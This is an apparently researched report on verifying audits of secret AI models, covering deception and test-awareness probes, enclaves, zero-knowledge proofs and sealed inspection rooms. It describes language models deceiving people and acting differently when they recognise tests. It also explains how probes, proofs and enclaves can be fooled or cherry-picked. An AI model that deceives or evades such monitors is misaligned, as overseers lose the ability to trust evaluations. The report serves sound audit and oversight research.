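| Input gradients | Measure how much a small change to each part of the input would change the output | Which words in the prompt triggered a refusal? |

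Steering is the only one of these that changes the model's computation. In the toy probe, subtracting 1 from the first activation would lower the score below the threshold, and every later layer would work from the changed activation. The auditor can then see whether the reply changes.

According to Apollo Research, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns related to recognising tests in its models Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. Apollo wants outside evaluators to get the same controls whenever a company uses them internally.

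Pour Demain's proposal describes the enclave hardware as ready for production use, but the interface as a design that still has to be built and tested. For the trial, Pour Demain used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that can capture and steer activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that Pour Demain also demonstrated its access controls, but they don't report how much information the controls let through.

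### The trial on GLM-5.1

McCann-Sayles and Verma ran GLM-5.1 on eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors (GPUs), both inside and outside an enclave. Ordinary serving took 6.7% longer inside the enclave than outside it. With vllm-lens attached in both cases, the model took 33.4% longer inside.

Their post reports a slowdown of 33–38% for GLM-5.1, but the 38% figure and the times in seconds seem to be for a second, unnamed model.

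| Set-up | Outside the enclave | Inside | Slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% | 6.7% |
| Recording off, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% | – |
| Recording off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% | 33.4% |

"Recording" saves time when serving a model. Without it, the computer's main processor (CPU) has to send the GPU hundreds of instructions for every token. Serving software normally records the whole sequence once, and a single instruction then makes the GPU replay it.

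vllm-lens can't work with these recordings. It attaches hooks to the model, which are small pieces of Python code that copy out the activations as each layer runs. Python runs on the CPU, so a replay on the GPU skips the hooks. The tool therefore turns recording off, and the CPU goes back to sending every instruction separately.

The enclave itself causes most of the slowdown. The second row of the table shows a 33% slowdown with recording off and no tool attached. The hooks added only about five percentage points.

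Sending instructions to the GPU one at a time is slow on any machine, and slower in an enclave, which has to protect the messages between the CPU and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured this on a newer chip, the B200. Sending one instruction took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in an enclave. The paper also timed an artificial version of one step of text generation, with about 181 instructions. When the CPU sent these one by one, the step took 2.6 milliseconds outside the enclave and 6.4 inside. When the GPU replayed a recording of them, it took 2.5 milliseconds outside and 2.6 inside.

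The percentages in the trial leave out a larger cost, because they compare vllm-lens in an enclave with vllm-lens outside one. Compared with ordinary serving outside an enclave, the second model took

2.168 ÷ 0.445 ≈ 4.9 times as long.

Turning recording off accounts for a factor of 3.6 in the overhead, which an audit would incur even without an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest that the software could keep recording for the layers that have no hooks, but they leave this to future work. Even an overhead factor of 4.9 is small compared with 71 to 93 for FlashProve, the fastest zero-knowledge system for large models, and it applies only while the audit is running.

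### Why the published slowdowns differ so much

In 2023, Nvidia put the overhead of confidential computing at less than 5%. Measurements from 2026 range from about 1% to over 100%. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports tests of both Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and the newer Blackwell generation (which includes the B200 and B300). *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) focuses on Blackwell, and *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a single H200. Nvidia also published new results in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

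| Measured by | Chips | Work | Cost of the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | 8 H200 | GLM-5.1, ordinary serving | 7% more time |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | 8 H200 | GLM-5.1 with vllm-lens | 33% more time |
| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama, 8 billion weights | 35–63% less output |
| Verma and Drean | 1 H200 | Llama, 8 and 70 billion weights | 8% and 1% less output |
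| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Kimi K2.6, standard software | 49–118% more time per token |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Several models, standard software | 1–28% less output for most models, but 2.4 times slower at worst |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1–8 B200 | Several models, tuned software | About 1–3% |
| Nvidia | B300 server | Qwen 3.5, 397 billion weights, tuned software | 1–8% less output |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 or 8 B300 | Training | 18–32% less output |
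| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Training | 10–13% |

Most of these figures come from companies that make or sell confidential computing, though not all of the results flatter it.

Some of the spread arises only because a slowdown can be reported as added time per token or as lost output. A 100% increase in time per token is a 50% loss of output, and the 33% increase in the GLM-5.1 trial would be a 25% loss.

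The load on the machine matters more. Much of the enclave's overhead is a fixed amount of time per step, so its share of the total falls when the GPU does more work in each step. On eight B300s, Verma and Drean measured 118% more time per token with one short request at a time, but 49% more with 32 long ones. Schambach and colleagues measured 63% less output with one request at a time and 35% less with 64. Load still doesn't explain why Verma and Drean measured a loss of only 8% with a Llama model of the same size on the same type of chip. Part of the reason may be that Schambach and colleagues used serving software from early 2025.

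Software changes can remove much of the performance loss. Ordinary serving software prepares the next step while the previous token is still being transferred from the GPU, but in an enclave the CPU has to wait for that transfer to finish. Nvidia changed some serving software so that this wait doesn't hold up other work. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss in one test just by switching off the feature that attempts the overlap. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 30–40% with unmodified software and attribute them to avoidable settings.

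### Why Blackwell chips lose more

A fixed delay slows a faster chip by a larger percentage. Suppose an enclave adds 4 milliseconds to every step. That is a 10% increase on a chip that needs 40 milliseconds per step and 25% on one that needs 16. Yin and Wang saw a similar pattern with two Blackwell chips, where the same software and workload lost about 10% on the slower RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the B300.

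Some of the difference between the generations comes from the hardware's design. Verma and Drean found that an enclave made sending an instruction 2.0 to 2.6 times slower on Hopper and 3.5 to 3.9 times slower on Blackwell. They couldn't fully explain this, because much of the relevant software is secret. When a model is spread over several GPUs, the switch that connects them can normally add up their partial results. In a Blackwell enclave, the GPUs have to add up the results themselves, because the switch is outside the protected area.

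The studies disagree about the rest. Yin and Wang attribute almost all of one 26% loss to 1,138 small copies from the CPU to the GPU, each taking 44 times as long in the enclave. They also report that turning recording off slowed the model equally inside and outside the enclave. In Verma and Drean's tests, turning it off added 25 to 35 percentage points to the loss from using the enclave, which fits the GLM-5.1 trial much better. The two teams used different models and software versions, so both results could be right. Both teams agree that the GPU's calculations run at nearly full speed and that the losses come from moving data and instructions.

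An auditor can reasonably use the low figures to estimate the overhead of running test questions through a well-tuned server. They are of little use for estimating the overhead of reading activations, because existing tools for reading them turn off the recording that makes the low figures possible. Nobody seems to have published figures for vllm-lens in a Blackwell enclave, where the overhead could be higher than on the H200s.

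### Enclaves across several GPUs

These enclaves can span eight GPUs. The GLM-5.1 trial used eight H200s, and Nvidia supports enclaves of up to eight B200s or B300s. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6, a successor to the trillion-weight Kimi K2, in an enclave of eight B300s. Some older accounts that treat the enclaves as limited to one GPU are out of date. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, describes confidential computing on the H100 as available for single chips, with versions for several chips expected later.

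On Hopper, one customer gets the whole group of GPUs, and the links between them stay unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts the links, so several customers can share a server, each with one, two, four or eight GPUs. Yin and Wang point out that the chips' signed reports don't yet cover the software that controls the switches between the GPUs, so customers have to trust the cloud company to run it properly.

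Published tests now go up to a single server, but none of the 2026 measurements cover the linked servers that Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need.

A company's choice of chips could also be a problem. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the newsletter writer elsiejang1, reports that Google's AI chips, called TPUs, don't yet support confidential computing, and that Anthropic runs its models on TPUs, Amazon's chips and Nvidia's chips. A company that normally serves a model on TPUs would have to move it to other hardware for the audit, which could slightly change the activations.

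### What may leave the enclave

The enclave prevents the auditor from copying the weights directly, but the auditor has to take some results out, and those could reveal something about the weights. The model calculates its activations from its weights, so detailed activations contain information about the weights. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), a paper on reconstructing neural networks, treats hidden activations and gradients as privileged information that helps recover a network's weights. Ordinary outputs can also leak information about the weights. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) cites earlier work that recovered information about a language model's final layer from its output scores.

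The amount of data gives a rough idea of the problem. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights and 32 layers, each layer produces 4,096 activations per token, and every weight and activation takes two bytes. The weights take up about 16 gigabytes. If the auditor runs 1,000 conversations of 512 tokens each, the activations take up about 134 gigabytes.

| What leaves the enclave | Approximate size | What the auditor can do with it |
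|---|---|---|
| Every layer's activations | 134 GB | Train and test any probe |
| One layer's activations | 4 GB | Train and test probes on that layer |
| One probe score per conversation | 4 KB | Try other thresholds and pick out suspicious conversations |
| The share of conversations above the threshold | A few bytes | Check one reported figure |

The reason to hold back a model's complete activations is secrecy, since copying them off the GPU would be quick even in an enclave. They would take up eight times as much space as the model itself, but copying them would take about 13 seconds at the 10 gigabytes per second that Yin and Wang measured on an H200.

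Limits on what data can leave the enclave therefore favour summaries. The auditor's probe can run inside the enclave with the model, and only its score for each conversation, or the percentage of conversations that set it off, has to come out. But an auditor who gets only the percentage can't see which conversations set off the probe. If most of them were about poker, the probe might be reacting to talk of bluffing rather than to deception. The auditor could spot that pattern from the scores, because it already has the conversations, but not from the percentage.

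The size of a result is only a rough guide to how much it reveals, since some small results reveal more than others. Many harmless-looking summaries can also add up, so a limit on each result isn't enough without a limit on the total. Pour Demain's proposal aims to limit what an auditor could extract. It is hard to say where that limit should be for a large language model, because the reconstruction methods in *Extraction meets Distillation* rely on the structure of a simpler kind of network. A company would probably also prefer a stricter limit than the evidence supports, to protect its most valuable asset.

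Companies may also want to hide the model's design. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of the weight file can be highly sensitive. A raw list of one layer's activations would reveal how wide the model is, and an auditor who could choose among the layers would learn how many there are.

A company that could veto individual results might also abuse the limits by blocking unfavourable results and citing secrecy. Pour Demain's proposal describes three ways to deploy the system, each dividing trust differently between the parties, partly to persuade more companies to take part.

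### Has a company allowed this on a secret model?

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published case of anyone studying a model's activations inside secure hardware. The closest is the double-blind pilot, which didn't examine activations. According to Trask and colleagues, some evaluators get direct access to secret weights for probing and steering, but they are mostly people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. Apollo argued for wider access in May 2026 but left researchers to work out the details of the protected infrastructure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have put in place.

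The GLM-5.1 trial is good evidence that the hardware can handle this kind of work on a very large model. It is much weaker evidence about secrecy, because an auditor could download GLM-5.1 anyway. The egress controls therefore had no secret to protect, and no developer had to decide which results it could safely release.

A secret model would also raise a practical problem that GLM-5.1 didn't. vllm-lens is an add-on for vLLM, which is open-source serving software, but Gemini ran on Google's own software in the pilot. A company that uses its own serving software would probably have to write the hooks itself, and the auditor would then need a way to check that the hooks return the activations the model actually used.

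## Whom and what must the auditor still trust?

An auditor who accepts a zero-knowledge proof must trust the underlying mathematics and the programmers who turned the model into equations. Accepting an enclave's signed report means trusting the chip's manufacturer and everyone who could interfere with the machine. If the test is instead re-run in an isolated facility, the auditor relies on guards, inspections and several computers that must produce the same result. Which method is good enough depends mostly on how far the audited party would go to cheat.

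In security engineering, a threat model is a set of assumptions about who might cheat and how. The table compares the three methods for a claim like the deception-probe figure. In the isolated facility, the company would load its weights and its records of the original test into computers with no outside connection. The computers would repeat the test and release only the outcome.

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Enclave | Re-running in an isolated facility |
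|---|---|---|---|
| Who could cheat | The company | The chip maker, the cloud operator, the software's authors, or whoever holds the machine | The company, with false records, or the auditor, by smuggling out the weights |
| What stops them | Mathematical problems that nobody can solve in practice, and careful checks of the code | Keys inside the chip, encrypted memory, measured software and locked doors | Hashes published beforehand, computers that must agree, guards and a sealed room |
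| What a failure would expose | The auditor to a false result, or the company's weights, depending on what fails | The auditor to a false result, and both the weights and the test questions to theft | All the weights and records in the room, or the auditor to a false result |

### The assumptions behind a proof

To forge a proof, a company would normally have to solve a mathematical problem too hard for any existing computer. In Wang's system this is the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a survey of 25 open-source proof tools. The survey identifies two types of proof that should withstand quantum computers, though their files are larger.

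Those two types also avoid a "trusted setup", which some other systems need. In a trusted setup, someone generates secret random numbers before the first proof and then has to destroy them, because anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs.

The code is a more ordinary source of trouble. People write the equations that stand for the model, and they can leave one out. In the earlier example of proved rounding, the company showed that 17 ÷ 5 rounds to 3 with two checks: that 2 × 17 + 5 = 10 × 3 + 9, and that the remainder, 9, is less than 10. If a programmer forgot the second check, the company could use

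2 × 17 + 5 = 10 × 2 + 19

to "prove" that 17 ÷ 5 rounds to 2. The cryptography would work perfectly and the answer would still be wrong. An auditor therefore needs someone competent to read the equations, as well as the program that checks the proofs.

A proof also covers only the weights that the company committed to, which may not be the ones its customers use. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) adds that a valid proof doesn't guarantee that the committed weights do as much work as their declared architecture suggests.

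Soundness and secrecy can fail separately. If a company forges a proof, the auditor believes a false number, but the weights stay secret. A proof can also reveal something about the weights to outsiders, as with Solberg's proofs, even though the number is correct. In either case, the company sees the auditor's test questions, because it needs them to run the test.

### The parties behind an enclave

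An enclave can also protect the questions, but more people could break that protection, starting with the chip maker. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the origin of the chip's keys as the hardest part to accept, because anyone who can certify a new key could in principle sign valid reports without owning a chip.

A large model needs graphics processors, so the auditor usually has to trust two manufacturers, Nvidia and either Intel or AMD. Outsiders can't inspect how these firms make their chips. Some open designs for a chip's security components are already in commercial products, but Gloria Z notes that the factories and supply chains are still opaque.

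The auditor may also have to trust the cloud operator. Enclaves are meant to make this unnecessary, but they don't always succeed. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes a flaw, made public in April 2026, that let a malicious operator read and change protected memory on AMD's processors and forge the signed reports without physical access to the machine.

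Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to researchers who found that a malicious operator could infer secrets from enclaves on Intel's chips. Intel says software inside the enclave can prevent this if its developers follow Intel's guidelines. An auditor who accepts that reply also needs to know whether the AI company's software follows them.

The encrypted connection to the enclave is another weak point. It is supposed to guarantee that the auditor's questions reach the right enclave, but the signed report identifies the software on a server, not the server's location. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could divert a user's connection from a verified server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection,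 and none prevented this.

The auditor must also trust the enclave's software. Gloria Z thinks incomplete measurements may be the most likely way for an enclave to fail. If the probe's threshold is in a settings file that the enclave doesn't measure, someone could change it from 1.5 to 2.5 without changing the measurements in the signed report. The security firm Trail of Bits repeatedly raised the problem of incomplete measurements when it audited WhatsApp's enclave system.

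The software also needs regular updates. In August, Intel (2026) released firmware fixes for flaws in its enclave module that it rated as high severity. Gloria Z argues that auditors should treat machines with the old version as insecure as soon as such a flaw becomes known. This raises the question of whether older audits are still reliable, because a report signed in July came from a machine that still had the flaw.

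Finally, the auditor must trust whoever holds the machine. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports that researchers with physical access have defeated several enclave products, including ones from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. *DDRop*, by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, added a further result in September 2026.

Intel and AMD don't promise protection against physical attacks of this type. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that they are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says the company plans no fixes. AMD is not completely consistent, because its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a different problem that also required physical access, while still calling it outside the product's threat model.

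Secondary sources can easily mislead auditors. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats one vendor's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The chip makers' own statements are better evidence, and they contradict that claim.

### When the audited company owns the data centre

The chip makers' position makes sense for their usual customers. A bank that rents a server from a cloud company wants protection from other customers and from curious administrators. The cloud company has locks and cameras, and little reason to sabotage one bank's calculations. The news site SecurityWeek reports that the researchers behind one of the physical attacks consider the likely attackers to be rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians, law enforcement, and people who handle memory modules during manufacture or shipping.

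When the audit takes place in the company's own data centre, however, the company has the most to gain from a false result and also employs the technicians and guards. It has as much time with the machine as it wants. It can buy identical machines and practise on them in private, a danger Cankaya raises about governments that applies equally to a large company.

The auditor carries most of the risk in this arrangement. The company already has the weights, so it loses nothing if its own enclave fails. But if the enclave fails, the auditor's secret test questions could leak, and the auditor could receive a false figure that still has a valid signature.

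Running the test on another firm's cloud protects the auditor better, but the company then has to send its weights to a data center it doesn't control, and anyone who breaks into the enclave there may get them. Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators took the larger risk.

### A willing company and its auditor

People who consider enclaves good enough usually assume the company will cooperate. Tinfoil (2026), which supplied the enclave for the GLM-5.1 trial, lists three benefits: the auditor knows it is testing the right weights, the company knows the weights are safe, and the auditor can later prove which tests it ran without revealing trade secrets. Tinfoil sells enclaves, and all three benefits depend on the hardware working as promised, but an ordinary contract would give the auditor and the company less assurance.

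*Auditor in a box* proposes putting an open language model in an enclave to answer questions about a company's private records. Both sides first sign a plan that fixes the questions and what may leave the enclave, which could be as little as one yes or no. The proposal assumes that each side may try to learn more than the plan allows, but that neither wants to be caught. It also assumes that the hardware and its signed reports are trustworthy.

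Whom the parties can trust depends on the setting. Two users might accept a server at Amazon because they both trust Amazon, while an arrangement between the United States and China would need far more care. The auditor should also return regularly to confirm that the company still uses the agreed checks in its real systems, because an enclave can't show what the company does elsewhere.

The assumption that nobody wants to be caught is important. Cankaya takes a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied cheats of this kind. Cheating doesn't pay if

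chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

If a false audit result were worth $100 million to a company and exposure would cost it $2 billion, any chance of detection above 5% would make cheating unprofitable on average. A listed company with large customers might well be in that position.

The rule works only if cheating leaves some trace, and someone who forges a report on their own machine may leave none. This is a good argument for seals, cameras and surprise inspections around an enclave. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, recommends a similar standard for AI chips in general, which would have to show that someone had tampered with them but wouldn't have to survive every attack. Ansari compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify what countries do with nuclear material.

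### Between rival states

That calculation is different for governments. A state might gain a military advantage by cheating, and could blame a suspicious result on a technical fault. It could also pressure a chip maker or have its intelligence agencies try to steal the keys.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring and controlling AI systems in use, and found that fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the AI system itself. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed exactly on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two.

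Gloria Z and Cankaya both worked on this problem at MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They largely agree about the threats but disagree about what to do next.

Gloria Z calls the security problems of enclaves "numerous and fixable". Engineers can find and repair most flaws over years of testing. Companies already want enclaves for private chatbots, so they have a commercial reason to fund some of this work. Open chip designs could gradually let outsiders check more of the hardware. But Gloria Z concedes that companies gain little from securing their products against a hostile state, and that nobody has a settled way to avoid trusting chip makers with the keys.

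Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the task. An auditor who wants to confirm the 1% figure needs evidence about one computation. An inspector enforcing a limit on AI development needs to know that no other computations took place. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the owner hid 1% of them, they could do 10²⁴ operations, a limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, in

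10²⁴ ÷ (100 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days.

Every enclave that the inspector looked at during those months could be working perfectly.

Cankaya wants researchers to put much less effort into developing AI chips that two rival states could both trust. The main evidence comes from nuclear arms control, where researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could accept and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An AI processor is far more complicated, and Cankaya cites research showing that a manufacturer can hide a malicious change that inspectors would struggle to find even with an electron microscope.

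### Using several manufacturers

*Attestable Audits* proposes running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that nobody has to rely on just one.

The benefit and the price are easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose there are three makers, and each one's enclave has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. If the auditor insists that all three results match, a false result needs all three enclaves to fail:

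0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

But each enclave also holds a copy of the model and the test, and one failure is enough to leak them. The chance of that is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%,

almost three times the risk with a single enclave.

The figure of 1 in 8,000 is also too optimistic, because the failures aren't really independent. A single piece of research led both Intel and AMD to publish notices in October 2025. And an auditor who trusts only one of the makers gets no extra assurance from the other two.

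For rival states, Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable to depend only on manufacturers from one country. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a second signature from one of them would give China little added assurance.

### A sealed room instead of a shared chip

Cankaya also uses several sets of computers, but puts them in a sealed room so that a compromised one can't easily send anything out. The design is a working draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes in it. It works as follows:

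1. Small devices on the data centre's network cables hash everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. The inspecting side receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
2. The inspecting side later picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The owner loads the matching data into an isolated room inside the same data centre.
4. At least three groups of computers check the data against the hashes and repeat the computation. Each side trusts one of the groups, and a third party trusts another.
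5. The groups compare their answers, and a result leaves the room only if they agree.

Each side needs to trust its own computers but not the other side's. Both sides also have to trust some simple parts, such as the glass splitters that copy a light signal from one fibre into two, which either side can inspect under a microscope.

The computers in the room still need fast AI chips, which may have hidden flaws. Cankaya proposes controlling each chip with a small, simple computer that its owner can secure. The small computer sends the chip the inputs but not the claimed answer. For the toy probe, the chip would receive the conversation and the weights but not the reported score of 2, so a compromised chip couldn't simply return that number.

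The paper is mainly about which models a country runs and what it uses them for. But the computers in the room can run any program both sides accept, and Cankaya suggests recording hashes or compressed versions of activations as additional evidence. So in principle, the computers could run a deception probe.

Random checks work well for a whole data centre, where 300 checks have a 95% chance of exposing an owner who has falsified 1% of the records. They suit the probe figure less well because it rests on only ten of the 1,000 conversations, and changing two or three of those ten would noticeably alter the result. An auditor would do better to re-run all 1,000, which is a small job for a modern server.

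Re-running works only if the computers can reproduce the original numbers exactly, including the rounding. Cankaya proposes that the owner record the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model was divided among the chips, and how many requests the chips were handling at each step. Only the number of requests changes during normal service. Cankaya reports using this method to reproduce the numbers from a model with 4 billion weights exactly.

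Mismatches will still happen for innocent reasons, such as a faulty memory chip. The agreement will soon collapse if the inspecting side treats each one as cheating, but if it accepts every excuse, the owner can cheat and blame the equipment. The two sides need a procedure for finding the cause, but Cankaya does not specify one.

The room needs guards, sensors and regular inspections for as long as it operates. The inspecting side's computers work directly on the owner's secrets, so a break in the isolation could expose everything in the room. A computer could also be rigged to disagree, and the missing result would reveal one bit of information. Stealing 16 gigabytes of weights this way would take 128 billion such failures, but a few could reveal the answer to a sensitive yes-or-no question. Cankaya therefore proposes limiting how many failures the inspecting side's computers may cause and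 investigating if they exceed the limit.

The design does little to keep auditors' tests secret, because the owner can watch the line that carries their requests into the room. This matters less when auditors choose from existing records than when they bring new questions.

Cankaya's fallback is to replace the room with zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical. These would clearly appeal to rival states, since no computer belonging to the inspecting side would handle the owner's data. The cable devices would still be needed, because a proof about one computation gives no information about the others.

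Cankaya judges the computational overhead of proofs partly from zkLLM, which is much slower than the newer FlashProve, so the fallback may be closer to practical use than the paper suggests. Cankaya also raises two concerns about what a proof can cover. Cankaya considers it an open problem to reproduce the rounding of real AI chips inside a proof, and notes that most systems require the owner to publish the model's architecture. For image-recognition networks, researchers have found a way to keep the architecture secret, so that the proof reveals only the model's approximate size.

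## What does a verified number say about the model?

A valid proof or signed report can show that a company's probe flagged 1% of a fixed set of conversations with one committed model, but not that the model is honest. That conclusion also depends on how often the probe is wrong and how the company chose the probe and the conversations.

### What a rate of 1% could mean

Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The company runs it on 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe flags

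(0.95 × 100) + (0.01 × 99,900) = 95 + 999 = 1,094.

Only 95 of the flagged transcripts, or about 9%, are deceptive. If the model had never deceived anyone, the probe would still have flagged about 1,000.

| Deceptive transcripts in 100,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.00% |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 1.09% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 1.94% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 900 | 10.40% |

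An auditor who knew the exact false-alarm rate could estimate the share of deceptive transcripts by subtracting the false alarms:

(0.01094 − 0.01) ÷ (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 100 in 100,000.

But someone has to measure the false-alarm rate, and a small error in it can greatly change the estimated number of deceptive transcripts. If the true rate were 0.9%, the same 1,094 flags would point to about 206 deceptive transcripts. If it were 1.1%, honest transcripts alone could account for all the flags. A test that produced ten false alarms on 1,000 honest transcripts would be consistent with any rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

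A verified rate near 1% is therefore almost no evidence either way. A rate of 10% would be much stronger evidence of a problem, if the false-alarm rate really is close to 1%. An auditor who also learned which transcripts the probe flagged could read those 1,094 instead of all 100,000 and find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones.

### How often probes are wrong

Published probes do very well on the kind of lie they were trained on and much worse on other kinds. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights, using conversations in which a hidden instruction told the model to lie or to be truthful. They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest reply, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The probes averaged 0.99 on new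 examples of the same kind of lie but only 0.67 on other kinds. More training examples often made the score on other kinds slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to one kind of lie.

Larger models aren't necessarily harder to check. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) prompted 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion weights, to lie about facts they could state correctly. Lie detectors generally did better on the more capable models.

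The same researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, then trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They checked that each model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They measured accuracy as the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so random guessing gives 0.5. The accuracy of a well-known deception probe fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on these models. The accuracy of a new probe, which reads the model's activations while it answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

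This drop matters more to an auditor than the encouraging results on large models, because the most worrying lies are those a model learned in training. But the drop may not occur in every model, since all 13 came from two closely related models with 27 billion weights.

Such failures can occur because a probe has learned to detect something that merely tends to accompany lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave models sums such as 7 + 6 and told them to answer in square brackets. They then compared the probes' scores for "(13)", which is true but ignores the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. On a model with 70 billion weights, nearly all the published probes tended to rate the false answers as more truthful, apparently because they had learned to detect disobedience.

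The researchers also trained their own probe, partly on examples where the instructions demanded a false answer. It passed this test perfectly and scored about 0.98 on models playing characters such as flat-earthers. Better training data helps, but the researchers expect their probe to have other, undiscovered weaknesses.

Probes for test awareness have similar problems. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, rewrote ordinary user questions in the style of a benchmark, for example as multiple-choice questions. A standard probe on a model with 8 billion weights classified 94.5% of the rewritten questions as tests. After training on examples that separated a question's format from its purpose, the probe made this mistake 7.2% of the time.

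*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested such probes on six models with 7 to 49 billion weights. AUROC was above 0.7 at each model's best layer, but no better than guessing at some other layers. The scores also had little connection with whether the models said they were being tested.

That mismatch is hard to interpret, because a model may detect a test without its output showing it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training a 27-billion-weight model to add the symbol "§" to its reply when it detected a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried ten probes they had built on the original model. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts, and none was reliable. The study covered only one model, but the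 researchers consider it an easy case because the model relied on obvious cues.

Apollo Research cites a 6.5% rate of unspoken test awareness for Mythos Preview. None of these studies examined the probes behind that figure, so they don't show that it is wrong, but they do show that outsiders would need to know the probes' error rates on that model before concluding much from it.

Even measured error rates can mislead, because someone has to decide which examples are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned a reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model told to play a liar may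 just be following instructions. The 95% catch rate in the example above would apply only to the kinds of deception that someone had collected and labeled.

### What the company can choose beforehand

A company can make many choices before it proves anything, and some of them greatly affect the result. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on a model with 9 billion weights. Each probe learned from a pair of instructions, one telling the model to be honest and the other to deceive. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the choice of layer only 2.7%.

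Across ten sets of test conversations, the usual instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. Picking the best probe for each set afterwards raised the average to 0.797. The researchers conclude that developers should match probes to the kind of deception they are worried about. That is sensible, but a company could use the same freedom to pick a probe that misses its own model's lies.

Building many probes and keeping a few is normal research practice. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes building 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers, and keeping the best from each dataset. The paper discloses this selection, but a proof about one of the six selected probes would not reveal that the other 474 existed.

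The threshold is another choice, and an honest mistake in setting it can change a result considerably. Cooney and colleagues repeated an earlier study whose probe caught 96% of lies in a role-play test, supposedly at a 1% false-alarm rate. They found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. When they corrected this, the catch rate fell to 73.2%. An enclave running the original code would have produced a valid signature for the 96% figure.

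The company can also choose which result to publish. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three studies and publishes only the one with a positive result. For a probe, luck could be enough. If a probe flags 1% of conversations on average, it has a 6.6% chance of flagging five or fewer in a random set of 1,000. A company that tried 20 such sets would have a

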